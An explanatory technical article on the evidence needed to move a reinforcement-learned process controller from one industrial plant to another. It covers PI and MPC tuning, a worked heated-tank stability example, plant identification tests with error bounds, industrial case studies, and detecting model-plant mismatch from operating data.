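# What evidence justifies moving a learned controller to a different physical plant

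## What changes when a controller moves to another plant

Process control keeps industrial equipment at the temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions its operators want. Control engineers call the equipment the plant, whether it is a distillation column, a building's chiller system or a tokamak (a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields). A controller takes measurements from the plant and adjusts valves, heaters or magnets in response. Traditionally, an engineer wrote the rule that turns measurements into actions. A learned policy is a controller whose rule comes from training, usually by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, mostly in a simulator, and adjusts a neural network towards the actions that score well.

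AI functions are now reaching ordinary industrial control rooms. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa began selling its CENTUM plant control system with such functions as standard on 19 November 2026, according to its press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Anyone who owns a policy that works on one plant (plant A) will eventually want to use it on a similar but not identical one (plant B). The evidence needed to justify the move depends on how the two plants differ and on the assumptions about plant A built into the controller.

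### The parts of a feedback loop

In a tank of liquid heated by steam, a valve controls how much heat goes in. The temperature of the liquid is the controlled variable, and the valve opening, in per cent, is the manipulated variable. The target temperature is the set-point. Anything else that changes the temperature, such as a sudden inflow of cold liquid, is a disturbance. In the feedback loop, the controller subtracts the measured temperature from the set-point, moves the valve according to the difference (the error), and repeats with the new measurement.

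Three numbers describe much of how the tank responds. In *The SIMC method for smooth PID controller tuning*, Skogestad and Grimholt (2011) take all three from one experiment, which for the tank means opening the valve a little, holding it there and recording the temperature. The delay is the time before the temperature starts to change. The time constant is the additional time it needs to cover 63% of its eventual change. The gain is that eventual change divided by the valve movement. Suppose plant A has a gain of 2 °C per %, a time constant of 10 minutes and a delay of 1 minute. If its valve opens by 1%, the temperature stays the same for the first minute, has risen by about 1.3 °C after 11 minutes, and eventually rises by 2 °C.

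### What each kind of controller assumes about its plant

The simplest controller in wide use is the proportional-integral (PI) controller:

$$u = u_0 + K_c\left(e + \frac{1}{\tau_I}\int e\,dt\right)$$

Here $u$ is the valve opening, $u_0$ its starting value and $e$ the error. The first term in the bracket reacts to the present error. The second adds up past error, so the valve keeps moving until the error is gone. An engineer chooses two settings, the controller gain $K_c$ and the integral time $\tau_I$. PID controllers add a third term for the error's rate of change. Skogestad's lecture slides, *PID tuning using the SIMC rule*, reproduce a 2001 paper in which he called PID by far the most common control algorithm in the process industry.

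A PI controller contains no description of its plant, but a known formula relates its settings to the plant's properties. For tight control, Skogestad and Grimholt recommend a controller gain of half the time constant divided by the product of plant gain and delay. For plant A, that is 0.5 × 10 / (2 × 1) = 2.5. If the plant changes, an engineer can use the new values to work out how the old settings will perform.

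Model predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit plant model. At every step, the program predicts the effect of candidate moves, finds the sequence predicted to best meet the control objective, and applies the first move. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015), report that practitioners commonly limit these models to gain, delay and time constant. They accept some model-plant mismatch (the difference between how the model responds and how the plant does) because people who aren't control experts can then judge whether the numbers are plausible and correct them by hand. An engineer who moves an MPC to plant B can step the valve, find a gain of 4 where the model has 2, and correct the model before switching the controller on. Engineers may not do this in practice, however. Forbes and colleagues cite a survey in which a third of Japanese MPC users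 named dealing with deteriorating performance as a major problem.

A learned policy usually has no entry in a plant model to correct. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) contrasts MPC with a trained agent that maps states directly to actions, without an explicit plant model and with almost no computation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares families of methods by how each represents its errors and what guarantees follow. For model-free reinforcement learning, it lists no explicit error model and no intrinsic guarantee about how the policy and plant behave together, so any guarantee has to come from something added to the policy.

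A learned controller's weights still contain assumptions about the plant it was trained on. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained the same network with the same algorithm on two models of a pendulum kept upright by a motor-driven cart: a detailed model and a linear simplification that left out mechanical friction. Both policies balanced the pendulum in simulation. The policy from the simple model even balanced the detailed model in simulation, though the cart swung slightly wider. On the real pendulum, it failed in three of five runs and shook the cart back and forth without settling in the other two. The policy from the detailed model balanced the real pendulum and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. A sensitivity analysis indicated that the simple model's omission of cart damping was probably one of the main causes of the other policy's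 poor performance.

Five runs on one laboratory rig is a small sample, and Xu and Tran tuned the learning rates separately. But the case shows that inspecting the policies would have helped little. Each policy they ran on the rig has 561 weights and biases. None of these is the damping coefficient, and an engineer who read them all would not learn that the training model had no friction.

### How two similar plants differ

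Plants built to the same drawings begin to differ when their parts are ordered. A larger valve passes more steam for each per cent of opening, which raises the gain, and a larger tank lengthens the time constant. Valves stick, and many have a curved response, so their gain at 20% open differs from their gain at 70%. A thermometer further down the outlet pipe adds delay, as does a slow instrument, which is why Skogestad counts the dynamics of the measurement as part of the process. A thermometer that reads 2 °C low causes a worse problem, because the controller holds the tank 2 °C too hot and the trends on the operator's screen don't show the error.

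Deposits on the heating surface lower the gain, and a change of feedstock alters how much heat the liquid needs. Forbes and colleagues list feedstock, ageing instruments and equipment, and new operating strategies among the factors that degrade an MPC's performance on a single plant over the years. Two plants differ in the same ways at any given time. Such differences can also arise within one plant during normal production. On paper machines, engineers group paper grades by weight and switch the MPC's models and tuning whenever production moves from one group to another.

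A policy often sends its output as a set-point to an existing PID controller, which moves the valve. From the policy's perspective, that PID controller is part of the plant. Skogestad and Grimholt remark that a visit to a process plant will usually reveal many badly tuned PID controllers. Two sites with identical equipment can therefore respond quite differently to the same policy. Forbes and colleagues think that industry underestimates how much these lower-level loops affect the controllers above them.

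These properties tend to change together, and a test that varies one at a time can miss their combined effect. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a test that changes several at once, designed for a newly commissioned tokamak whose response is not yet fully characterised. The two evaluation plants differed from the simulated training plant in their turbulence model, plasma-edge settings, density profile and the share of heating power that the plasma absorbs. Where the heating beams stayed at their upper limit, the final error differed between the two evaluation plants, so success on one would have been a poor guide to the size of the error on the other.

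### Four things people call redeployment

"We are redeploying the controller" can mean at least four things, and the evidence from plant A is worth something different in each.

Moving a controller may mean running the weights used on plant A, unaltered, on plant B. The evidence from plant A is then about the same control rule, and only the plant is new. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports a simulation of this kind. The researchers trained a policy on a plant model reconstructed from one plasma discharge, then ran it without retuning on that model and on three others from different discharges. On all four, it recovered from the initial offset within about 10 to 19 milliseconds and then followed the commanded movement. Oddly, the largest overshoot came on the model it had trained on. The result is encouraging about variation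 within one machine, but moving to a second machine with different coils and power supplies is a bigger step.

Moving a controller may mean starting with the same weights and continuing to train them on plant B. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Reinforcement Learning for Process Control Using Transfer Learning*, call pre-training followed by fine-tuning the most common approach to transfer in reinforcement learning. They also describe conventional deep reinforcement learning as sensitive to model-plant mismatch, which is the reason to fine-tune. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a policy first learns offline from a model of a chemical reactor. The method then collects measurements, actions and rewards from the real process and feeds them to the same training algorithm. After the first update, the policy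 on plant B is no longer the one tested on plant A. Those tests still apply to the starting policy, but a safety case now also needs evidence about how far the updates can change the policy and what happens on the plant during them.

Moving a controller may also mean retraining the same algorithm from scratch on a simulator or on data from plant B. Only confidence in the training procedure carries over. The pendulum experiment shows that this confidence is worth little without a good model, since the same algorithm and network design produced both the policy that worked and the policy that fell off the track. A retrained policy is a new controller, and its builders have to test it as one.

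In the loosest sense, moving a controller means giving plant B the same kind of network, with the same inputs and outputs, and the same hard bounds on what the policy may command. The bounds can be valuable evidence because they hold whatever the network's weights are. But their values were chosen for plant A. A rule that lets the valve move at most 5% per minute allows twice the heating on a plant with twice the gain.

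### A heated tank, moved

The tank makes it possible to follow a failed transfer with pencil and paper. A PI controller stands in for the learned policy here, so that the reader can check the arithmetic; with a neural network there would be none to check. Plant A is the tank from above and its controller has a gain of 2.5 and an integral time of 10 minutes. (The full tuning rule would shorten the integral time to 8 minutes. Ten matches the time constant and keeps the algebra clean.)

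In the notation control engineers use, dividing by $s$ means adding up over time and $e^{-s}$ means a delay of one minute. Multiplying controller and plant gives the behaviour once round the loop:

$$2.5\,\frac{10s+1}{10s}\times\frac{2e^{-s}}{10s+1}=\frac{0.5\,e^{-s}}{s}$$

The two $(10s+1)$ terms cancel, so the temperature moves towards the set-point at a rate, per minute, of 0.5 times the error one minute earlier. We call this factor of 0.5 the loop gain.

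Whether this loop is stable, meaning that errors die out instead of growing, depends on one number, the loop gain times the delay. This is the share of an error that the controller acts to correct before the thermometer shows the first effect of the correction. Haskovec (2020) describes three ranges for this number in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*. Up to $1/e$, about 0.37, the error can fade without swinging past zero. Between $1/e$ and $\pi/2$, about 1.57, the error swings back and forth, but the swings die away. Above $\pi/2$, the swings grow without bound.

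Plant A has a product of 0.5. Plant B has a valve that passes twice as much steam and a thermometer twice as far down the pipe, so its gain and delay are both twice those of plant A, while its time constant is still 10 minutes. The controller keeps the same settings. The last two columns come from solving the loop equation for a set-point increase of 10 °C.

| Plant | Gain (°C per %) | Delay (min) | Loop gain × delay | First peak above the new set-point | Afterwards |
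|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.4 °C | settles |
| A with double gain | 4 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 5 °C | settles, each peak about a fifth of the last |
| A with double delay | 2 | 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 5 °C | settles likewise, half as fast |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 15 °C | each peak nearly twice the last, every 7.5 minutes |

On plant B, the controller outputs a correction twice the size of the error before measurements show any effect from the first part of that correction. The resulting oscillations grow until the valve hits its stops.

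Doubling either the gain or the delay alone leaves the loop stable. Skogestad and Grimholt calculate that a loop with these settings tolerates an increase in either one by a factor of up to 3.14, provided the other stays fixed. Plant B doubles both, and the combined factor of 4 exceeds 3.14, so the loop becomes unstable. An engineer who checked each doubling separately would wrongly accept plant B.

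### What the evidence has to support

"It will work on plant B" bundles together several claims, and evidence for one can be silent on the rest.

The most basic claim is that the loop is stable, but a stable loop can still overshoot too far. In the two middle rows of the table, the loop is stable but overshoots by 5 °C, compared with 0.4 °C on plant A. If the product spoils at 3 °C above the set-point, the batch is lost. A second claim is therefore that the plant stays within its limits, including on the way to the set-point and during disturbances. This claim needs either evidence about the size of the swings or a separate layer that enforces the operating envelope (the limits that hold regardless of the controller's output).

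Plant B usually has a controller already, the incumbent, and its owner will want to know that the policy does no worse. A comparison in simulation can settle this only if the gain is large enough. *Amortized Feedback Planning* (2026) gives the bookkeeping. Call the amount by which the new policy undercuts the incumbent's cost its saving, and suppose that the model misjudges the cost of the new policy by at most $e_1$ and that of the incumbent by at most $e_0$. Then

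$$\text{saving on the plant}\;\ge\;\text{saving in the model}-(e_0+e_1)$$

Suppose the policy's simulated cost is 8 units lower than the incumbent's, and each estimate could be wrong by 5. The errors could add up to 10, so the policy might be 2 units worse on the real plant. The formula does not use the fact that the incumbent has already been running. If plant B's records confirm the incumbent's simulated cost, $e_0$ drops out and the policy's cost is at least 3 units lower. This still depends on $e_1$, the error for a policy that has never run on the plant. According to *Amortized Feedback Planning*, such a bound has to cover the complete controller as it will run, so a trial of a single action is not enough.

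The plant also changes after the controller is commissioned. Forbes and colleagues observe that after an MPC has run for a few years, the conditions of the original comparison often no longer apply, so its current benefit can't be measured precisely. Some drift is harmless to stability, such as deposits on the tank's heating surface, which lower the gain and make the loop sluggish. Other changes reduce the stability margin, as when a maintenance crew fits a larger valve during a shutdown and doubles the gain. A test done at commissioning covers neither kind of change. For the claim to remain justified, someone has to either bound how far the plant can drift or keep monitoring the residuals (measured output minus model-predicted output) for signs of drift.

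## Testing the new plant and putting error bounds on its model

A plant test is needed to find that plant B has a gain of 4 where the model has 2. On the heated tank, the test involves opening one valve and watching one thermometer. An industrial MPC may have twenty manipulated variables and forty controlled ones, and its test takes days. Yucai Zhu, who founded the identification-software company Tai-Ji Control, put the pre-test at 10% of a traditional MPC project and the main test and model fitting at another 40%, according to Control Global's *Yucai Zhu, president of Tai Ji Control*. Most of the industrial cases below come from Zhu and users of the company's software, so their comparisons of old and new methods should be read with some caution.

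### The pre-test

Before the main test, engineers bump each manipulated variable on its own. McMillan and Weiner, in *Model Predictive Control*, describe holding each bump until the plant has shown 98% of its response. The bumps give a rough settling time and gain, which the engineers need to plan the main test. They also reveal faulty equipment. McMillan often found valves that did not move for steps smaller than 5%, or responses so small that measurement noise distorted them. The rule of thumb was to make the step more than five times the valve's dead band (how far the command can change before the valve moves) and large enough that the response was five times larger than the noise.

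This rule can conflict with the plant's limits. Suppose plant B's valve has a dead band of 0.2%. The step then has to exceed 1%, and with a gain of 4 °C per %, it will eventually heat the tank by more than 4 °C. If the product spoils at 3 °C above the set-point, the engineer has to either repair the valve or reverse a 1% step within about 14 minutes. Someone who assumed plant A's gain of 2 would expect the same step to level off at 2 °C and see no reason to reverse it.

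The PID loops underneath the controller should be in their final state before the main test begins. In *How to Setup and Identify Process Models for Model Predictive Control*, the consultant Mark Darby advises testing in the configuration that the MPC will use. If the MPC will send set-points to flow controllers, the test should move those set-points, not the valves. The same applies to a learned policy that sends set-points to PID loops. If someone retunes a loop after the test, the model no longer describes the plant that the policy will run on.

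### Choosing the test signal

In the traditional main test, engineers step each manipulated variable by hand, one after another, around the clock. Zhu (2002), in *New Developments in Industrial MPC Identification*, says this takes 15 to 20 days for a large refinery unit. The engineers can watch every response and learn how the plant behaves. But moving one variable at a time gives poor information about the ratios between responses, which matter when several controlled variables tend to move together.

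The main alternative is generalised binary noise, a signal that jumps between two levels at random moments. The engineer chooses the distance between the levels and the average time between jumps. Each valve can follow its own random pattern, so software can move many valves at once and still work out which one caused which response. For a crude unit (the distillation columns that first separate a refinery's crude oil), *Turning Data to Models* (Zhu, Butoyi and van Aalst) gives typical values of 50 to 60 minutes between jumps and 90 to 120 hours for the whole test.

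The time saved can be large. Zhu's *Progress in MPC Identification* describes a 52-hour test with random signals on a vacuum distillation unit at a European refinery, where an earlier step test had taken about 12 days. The new model generally had larger gains and included two responses that the old one lacked. The old controller had sometimes overreacted, very likely because some of its model gains were too low. When the model gain for a valve is too low, an MPC moves the valve too far, much as the PI controller from plant A did on plant B.

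The operating conditions a test covers matter as much as the test signal. Darby tells McMillan and Weiner that engineers need to test near the expected constraint limits as well as at the normal operating point. Many MPCs include an economic optimiser that pushes the plant towards whichever limits are most profitable, so the plant may spend much of its time there. If a valve's response is curved, a model fitted only at the normal operating point will have the wrong gain near the limits. A learned policy rewarded for throughput or low energy use is likely to push the plant towards its limits too. However, Forbes and colleagues point out that the experiments that yield the best data are also likely to push the plant past its current operating limits. Some sites accept small, short-term losses of production or quality to get better data.

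### Testing with a controller switched on

In an open-loop test, no controller corrects the controlled variables while the inputs move. Zhu describes one that went badly on a deethanizer, a column that separates ethane and lighter gases from propane and heavier ones. Normal operation required one temperature inside the column to stay within a 6 °C range, but the step sizes from the pre-test were too large, and the temperature varied over about 20 °C. An operator intervened, and later the column flooded (liquid built up inside it). The test lasted 55 hours, and an MPC that used the resulting models performed poorly.

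The engineers repeated the test with an existing PI controller holding the temperature. They added random signals to that controller's set-point and to two flows. This time the temperature stayed within 7 °C for 53 hours, even though production planning cut the feed by about a fifth halfway through. The MPC built from these data went into service smoothly. This is encouraging for someone moving a policy to plant B, because plant B's existing controller can do the same job during the test.

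Some plants must be tested in closed loop because they are unstable without control. One is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a benchmark. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) tests it in closed loop and varies the purge flow, because varying temperatures could set off a runaway reaction.

Closed-loop data contain a trap, though. Suppose an engineer skips the test signals and fits a model to ordinary operating records from the heated tank. To keep the arithmetic short, let the controller be purely proportional, with a gain of 2.5. For each degree that a disturbance adds to the temperature, the controller closes the valve by 2.5%. The records then show high temperatures alongside small valve openings:

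$$T-T_{\text{set}}=-\frac{1}{2.5}\,(u-u_0)=-0.4\,(u-u_0)$$

A straight-line fit gives a gain of −0.4 °C per %, when the true gain is +2. The line fits the data perfectly, but it describes the inverse of the controller. Identifying the plant requires excitation, which means moving the inputs or set-points independently of the disturbances, with changes large and varied enough to reveal how the plant responds. Zhu notes that control theorists established this decades ago, yet some engineers still believed that only open-loop tests could work. The fitting method must also suit closed-loop data, since some methods give biased models however long the test runs.

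### From data to a bound

*Multivariable process identification for MPC* (Zhu, 1998) introduced the asymptotic method, which attaches an error bound to every input-output model. The method first fits a large model that predicts each measurement from many past measurements and inputs, then simplifies it while preserving its behaviour at the frequencies that matter for control.

The bound applies to the frequency response. If a valve opens and closes in a smooth wave, the temperature eventually follows in a wave of the same frequency, with its own height and lag. The frequency response gives the relative height and the lag at each frequency. At very low frequencies, the relative height is simply the gain. For the response of controlled variable $i$ to manipulated variable $j$, Zhu and colleagues give this bound, which holds with a probability of 99.9%:

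$$\left|G_{ij}(\omega)-\hat G_{ij}(\omega)\right|\le 3\sqrt{\frac{n}{N}\,\big[\Phi^{-1}(\omega)\big]_{jj}\,\Phi_{v_i}(\omega)}$$

Here $G$ is the plant's true response at frequency $\omega$, and $\hat G$ is the model's. The order of the large model is $n$, and $N$ is the number of samples. $\Phi$ and $\Phi_{v_i}$ describe how strongly the test inputs and the disturbances in the controlled variable, respectively, move at each frequency. With a single input, the product of the last two terms is disturbance power divided by input power. The square root is the standard deviation of the estimate (sigma), hence the name three-sigma bound.

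According to the formula, doubling the size of the input moves halves the model's error, as does making the test four times as long. Doubling the average time between jumps halves the error at low frequencies but doubles it at high ones. Suppose ten hours of testing on plant B give a gain of 4 ± 0.8. Narrowing that to ± 0.4 takes either moves twice as large or forty hours of testing. Sometimes the wider bound is enough. With plant B's delay and time constant, even a gain of 3.2, the lower end of the range, makes the loop unstable under plant A's PI settings, so the engineer can reject those settings without more testing.

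The usual way to validate a model is to feed it the recorded inputs and compare its output with the recorded measurements. In *Progress in MPC Identification*, Zhu calls this very questionable for closed-loop data, because the inverse of the controller can also fit the data well. An error bound on each response is more useful, provided the bound is sound.

The error bounds on a fitted model can be misleading. In *Assessing the quality of identified models through the asymptotic theory*, Garatti, Campi and Bittanti simulated a small plant in closed loop and collected 10,000 samples, but made the variance of the external test signal a millionth of the noise variance. The fitted model was badly wrong, and the 99% confidence region was a narrow band around it. With so little excitation, two quite different sets of parameters fit the data almost equally well. The fitting procedure chose the wrong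 one, and the formula for the confidence region accounted only for how well the data distinguished that set from similar ones. The published parameters imply a steady-state gain of −0.6 for the wrong set, while the true gain is +1, so an engineer who knew which way the plant should respond would have caught the error.

Garatti and colleagues add that the theory essentially assumes a model structure capable of representing the real plant. If the structure is wrong, the bound covers only the part of the error caused by noise. Forbes and colleagues find such structural errors in practice, because automatic delay estimates are not always accurate, especially with closed-loop data.

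Another approach, from Campi and Weyer's *Non-Asymptotic Confidence Sets for the Parameters of Linear Transfer Functions* (2010), does not rely on large samples. It constructs regions that contain the true response with a chosen probability for any finite set of data, under almost any kind of noise. The engineer must be able to choose the input signal, which is reasonable for a planned test but rules out most historical records.

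### Grades and the expectation matrix

A large MPC has hundreds of possible input-output pairs, too many for engineers to study every bound in detail. The asymptotic method compares each bound with the size of the model's response at low and middle frequencies, and grades the model A (very good), B (good), C (marginal) or D (poor, or no model exists).

The engineers also fill in an expectation matrix, with a column for each manipulated variable and a row for each controlled variable. In *Towards a Low Cost and High Performance MPC*, Zhu and Patwardhan allow four entries: a plus sign for an expected positive gain, a minus sign for an expected negative gain, a question mark for an uncertain relationship, and "No" where the engineers are sure there is no relationship. The heated tank's entry is a plus, so the check would reject the model with a gain of −0.4 however well it fitted the data.

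Their software automatically uses a model if it has grade A, B or C and its gain has the expected sign. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they recommend using only A and B models, and either improving the test or setting the model to zero if it gets a C. As models pass, the software switches on the corresponding variables while the test continues for the rest. The controller can therefore start working before every model is ready, without acting on relationships that the test has not established.

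A large controller needs a model with accurate ratios between gains as well as correct signs. Darby warns, in McMillan and Weiner, that fitted models do not automatically obey material balances. Small errors in the gain ratios can make the plant appear to have more freedom than it does, and an MPC's optimiser may exploit this. A policy trained on a simulator built from the same models could exploit it too.

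### The crude unit at Ras Tanura

Zhu and Patwardhan report how this worked on a crude unit at Saudi Aramco's Ras Tanura refinery. The unit's MPC was almost five years old, and changes to the equipment had made its models inaccurate. The controller had 18 manipulated variables, 35 controlled variables and 6 disturbance variables (measured inputs that the controller does not move). The unit took two hours to settle after a change. Conventional open-loop testing would have taken an estimated two to three weeks. The automated test took 4.5 days, after a day or two spent connecting the software.

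All 18 manipulated variables moved at once, in closed loop. The engineers fitted new models every day and changed the step sizes where the grades were poor.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 21 | 29 | 32 |
| B | 20 | 29 | 50 | 54 |
| C | 10 | 13 | 22 | 20 |
| D | 82 | 67 | 59 | 63 |
| Total | 124 | 130 | 160 | 169 |
| A or B | 26% | 38% | 49% | 51% |

The engineers stopped at 51% because the relationships they considered critical had become accurate enough. The percentage is a poor measure of that accuracy. The number of graded models grew from 124 to 169 during the test, so the percentages describe different sets of models. The number of Ds also rose on the last day.

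Where the engineers expected a response, a remaining D means that the test did not bring that response clearly out of the noise. Some inputs at Ras Tanura were hard to identify because of process problems such as possible fouling. Where the engineers were unsure whether to expect a response, a D may be the right grade. If a valve has no effect on a temperature, the resulting model is only noise, and the error bound is large compared with the model. The published totals do not separate the two cases, so they don't show how many of the 63 Ds were failures. To judge plant B, an engineer would have to go through the Ds pair by pair, starting with the ones the controller relies on.

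The two to three weeks was an estimate, and the paper gives no figures for how well the controller performed with the new models. The case is good evidence that the method saves time but weaker evidence that it improves control. The old controller also had no hard measure of model quality, and the new test flagged some of its existing relationships as uncertain.

Engineers do not always follow the grades. Zhu, Xu and colleagues describe two very similar units in Nanjing that make terephthalic acid, a raw material for polyester, in *Development and Application of an Integrated MPC Technology*. On a distillation tower in the first unit, 11 hours of testing were enough for most of the manipulated variables. Most models for the disturbance variables were graded D, and the engineers left those variables off. The unit's reactor section was harder to test because it was running 30% above its design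 capacity and the operators were worried. A planned 50-hour test was cut to three 10-hour tests, and most of the resulting models were graded D. The engineers chose models by hand where the responses agreed with their knowledge of the process, filled gaps with models from many years earlier, and switched on the controller, which reduced variation somewhat.

The engineers used almost the same controller design on the second unit, which was nearly identical to the first, but each unit kept models fitted to its own data. The second unit's models were three years old and mostly graded A to C, and the engineers reused them without a new test because the process had not changed much. Control improved on that unit too.

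### What a tested model gives a learned policy

A learned policy usually contains no plant model to correct, so even an accurate model of plant B leaves it unchanged. But the engineer can use that model to test the policy in simulation, first as fitted and then with the gains and delays at the edges of their bounds, and reject the policy if it fails any of these tests. If it passes them all, the result is only as good as the bounds and the range of situations simulated.

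The switch-on rule is hard to apply to a policy. When a valve is unavailable, an MPC recalculates its moves using the others, but a network that learned to move five valves together has no such step. If the engineers freeze one output because its models are poor, the policy is controlling a plant with four working valves, a situation that its training may not have included. Forbes and colleagues note that even MPC algorithms make no explicit use of the uncertainty estimates. Instead, the engineer makes the controller less aggressive on the affected variables or discards the doubtful models. The engineer can do neither with a policy unless its builders provided for it.

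The closed-loop test on the deethanizer worked partly because it kept the column close to normal operation, where a linear model fits well. This suits an MPC that will also keep the column there. But a learned policy may respond to a large disturbance by moving the plant to conditions the test didn't cover, and the three-sigma bound does not include the error from using a linear model where the plant's response is nonlinear.

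A nonlinear model can follow the curve if the test supplies data along it. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification*, Witmeur, Cruz and colleagues (2026) argue that the main error in flexible nonlinear models usually comes from the model's structure, not from noise, so a test should cover the relevant states as evenly as possible. They trained a policy to generate the test signal and compared it with standard signals of the same maximum size. On a simulated mass on a nonlinear spring, the states reached spanned 19% of the target region with a common multi-frequency signal, 45% with a swept sine wave and 72% with the learned signal, though the learned signal left a hole in the middle. On a second system, the learned signal spanned a slightly smaller range than the multi-frequency signals but covered it more evenly. Both systems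 had only two state variables, and the policy trained on their exact equations, which nobody has for a new plant. Witmeur and colleagues have not yet shown that better coverage produces better models.

Covering more states also brings the plant nearer its limits. Xie and Bemporad (2025), in *Online design of experiments by active learning for nonlinear system identification*, measured this trade-off on a simulated pair of water tanks. Their method chooses each input to explore where a neural network model is uncertain, and can penalise predicted violations of limits on the water level. The penalty cut the average violation by about 90%, but raised the share of variation in the test data that the model failed to explain from 1.8% to 2.9%. Random inputs that ignored the limits left 2.1% unexplained. The test data came from random inputs without the penalty, so some of the lost accuracy is probably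 in states that the limits kept out of the training data. These scores are for predictions one step ahead. Simulating a policy feeds predictions back into the model hundreds of times, and small errors can accumulate.

Neither experiment involved a working process plant, and methods for full-sized ones are still immature. The review *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) calls input design especially critical for learned models, because they often need massive amounts of data that are difficult to collect in control applications. It lists designing tests that also guarantee the properties a controller needs as an open question. Keeping the existing controller running during the test is also harder with nonlinear models. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) recovers the plant from its closed-loop response and the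 known controller. In a nonlinear loop, the effect of the noise depends on the test signal, which can bias the model, whereas in a linear loop the two effects separate exactly.

Until such methods mature, an engineer can at least compare the states that plant B visited during its test with those that the policy visits when it runs on the fitted model. The comparison is somewhat circular, since a wrong model can also be wrong about which states the policy will reach. But if the policy heats the simulated tank to 15 °C above the highest temperature in the test data, the simulation is extrapolating, and the error bounds from the test no longer apply.

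## Detecting mismatch from operating data

A plant test shows how plant B responded while the test was running. Plants change afterwards, and some owners won't allow a test, so engineers have looked for ways to detect model-plant mismatch from ordinary operating records. Most of these methods run a model alongside the plant, feed it the same valve movements, and study the residual, which is the difference between the plant's measured output and the model's prediction.

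### What the residual contains

Let $G$ stand for the plant's true response to its inputs $u$, and $\hat G$ for the model's. The mismatch is $\Delta = G-\hat G$. The measured output is $y=Gu+v$, where $v$ is the combined effect of disturbances and noise, and the model's prediction is $\hat y=\hat G u$. Subtracting the prediction from the measurement gives

$$e = y-\hat y = \Delta u + v$$

Suppose plant B differs from plant A only in its gain, which is 4 °C per % instead of 2 °C per %, and an engineer runs plant A's model alongside plant B. If the valve opens by 3%, the tank eventually warms by 12 °C but the model predicts 6 °C, and the residual of 6 °C remains for as long as the valve stays there. If the valve never moves, the difference in gain doesn't affect the residual. The residual then consists only of disturbances and noise, and it would look the same if plant B's gain were 4, 40 or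 −4.

Even when the valve does move, the size of the residual is a poor guide to how much the mismatch harms control. If the gain is right but the delay is 2 minutes instead of 1, the residual after the same 3% step peaks at about 0.6 °C in the second minute and then fades. Doubling the delay makes the PI loop overshoot by 5 °C, just as doubling the gain does, but the residuals from the two errors differ by a factor of ten.

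### How feedback hides mismatch

According to the equation, a strong correlation between the residual and the valve position should mean a large $\Delta$ in an open-loop test, where the valve moves independently of the disturbances. Under feedback, the valve responds to the disturbances, so the two can be correlated even when $\Delta$ is small.

Suppose cold liquid flows into plant A and would cool the tank by 2 °C. The controller opens the valve by 1%, and the temperature returns to the set-point. The model does not account for the cold liquid, so it predicts a rise of 2 °C, and the residual settles at −2 °C. Now suppose a colder inflow would cool the tank with the doubled gain by 4 °C. The controller again opens the valve by 1%, the temperature returns to the set-point, and the residual settles at −2 °C. Once both tanks have settled, their records are identical, although the model's gain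 is correct for the first tank and half the true value for the second. On the second tank, the mismatch also makes the residual only half the size of the disturbance.

The problem is a general one, as Badwe, Shah and colleagues, in *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection in MPC Applications using Partial Correlation Analysis*, point out in the first remark of their derivation. In the control structure they analyse, a common way of representing MPC, the controller $Q$ acts on the set-point $r$ minus the residual, so $u=Q(r-e)$. If the set-points stay where they are, $r$ is zero (every quantity here is a change from its starting value), and

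$$e=-Q^{-1}u$$

This equation contains neither the plant nor the mismatch, so the relation between the residual and the input depends only on the controller. Correlating the two recovers the inverse of the controller, much as the straight-line fit to closed-loop records did for the tank. A small residual during steady operation is therefore not evidence that the model fits.

A set-point change distinguishes the two cases. If the operator raises the set-point by 6 °C, plant A's valve opens by 3% and the residual stays at zero. With the doubled gain, the valve opens by only 1.5%, so the model predicts a rise of 3 °C and a residual of 3 °C appears.

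Badwe and colleagues think it safe to assume that set-points change enough in a typical MPC, because the economic optimiser above it keeps recalculating them. This assumption is less safe elsewhere. Olivier and Craig (2012), in *Model-plant mismatch detection and model update...*, applied the same method to a simulated ore mill and had to raise the mill's load set-point from 45% to 50% to get usable data. They concede that this isn't very realistic, since a real mill has to hold its load constant to achieve maximum throughput. If the set-points never change, the engineer may have to change them deliberately, which amounts to a small plant test.

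### Valves that move together

A multivariable controller creates a second source of confusion. If it usually opens valves 1 and 3 together and the model has the wrong gain for valve 1, the residual rises and falls with valve 3 as well. Partial correlation deals with this by removing the influence of the other valves before comparing anything. Badwe and colleagues' method has five steps:

1. Choose a stretch of data with enough set-point changes.
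2. Fit a model from the set-points to each valve, and keep only the valve movement that the set-points explain. Disturbances don't depend on the set-points, so this removes the part of the movement that feedback contaminates.
3. Subtract from that movement whatever the other valves can predict.
4. Subtract from the residual whatever the other valves can predict.
5. Correlate the two remainders. A correlation clearly different from zero points to mismatch between that valve and that measurement.

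The test used a simulated plant with three working valves and three measurements, and one day of data sampled once a minute. The model underestimated two of valve 1's gains by 50%. The table gives the partial correlation first, with the plain correlation in brackets.

| | Valve 1 | Valve 2 | Valve 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement 1 | 0.38 (−0.63) | 0.05 (0.29) | 0.08 (−0.88) |
| Measurement 2 | 0.40 (−0.62) | −0.03 (0.28) | −0.04 (−0.87) |
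| Measurement 3 | 0.01 (−0.01) | −0.01 (−0.02) | 0.01 (0.00) |

The partial correlations of 0.38 and 0.40 identify the two faulty models. The strongest plain correlation, −0.88, is for valve 3, whose models were perfect. The plain correlations for valve 1 are negative, although they should be positive because the model underestimates the positive true gains, so the residual should rise when the valve opens.

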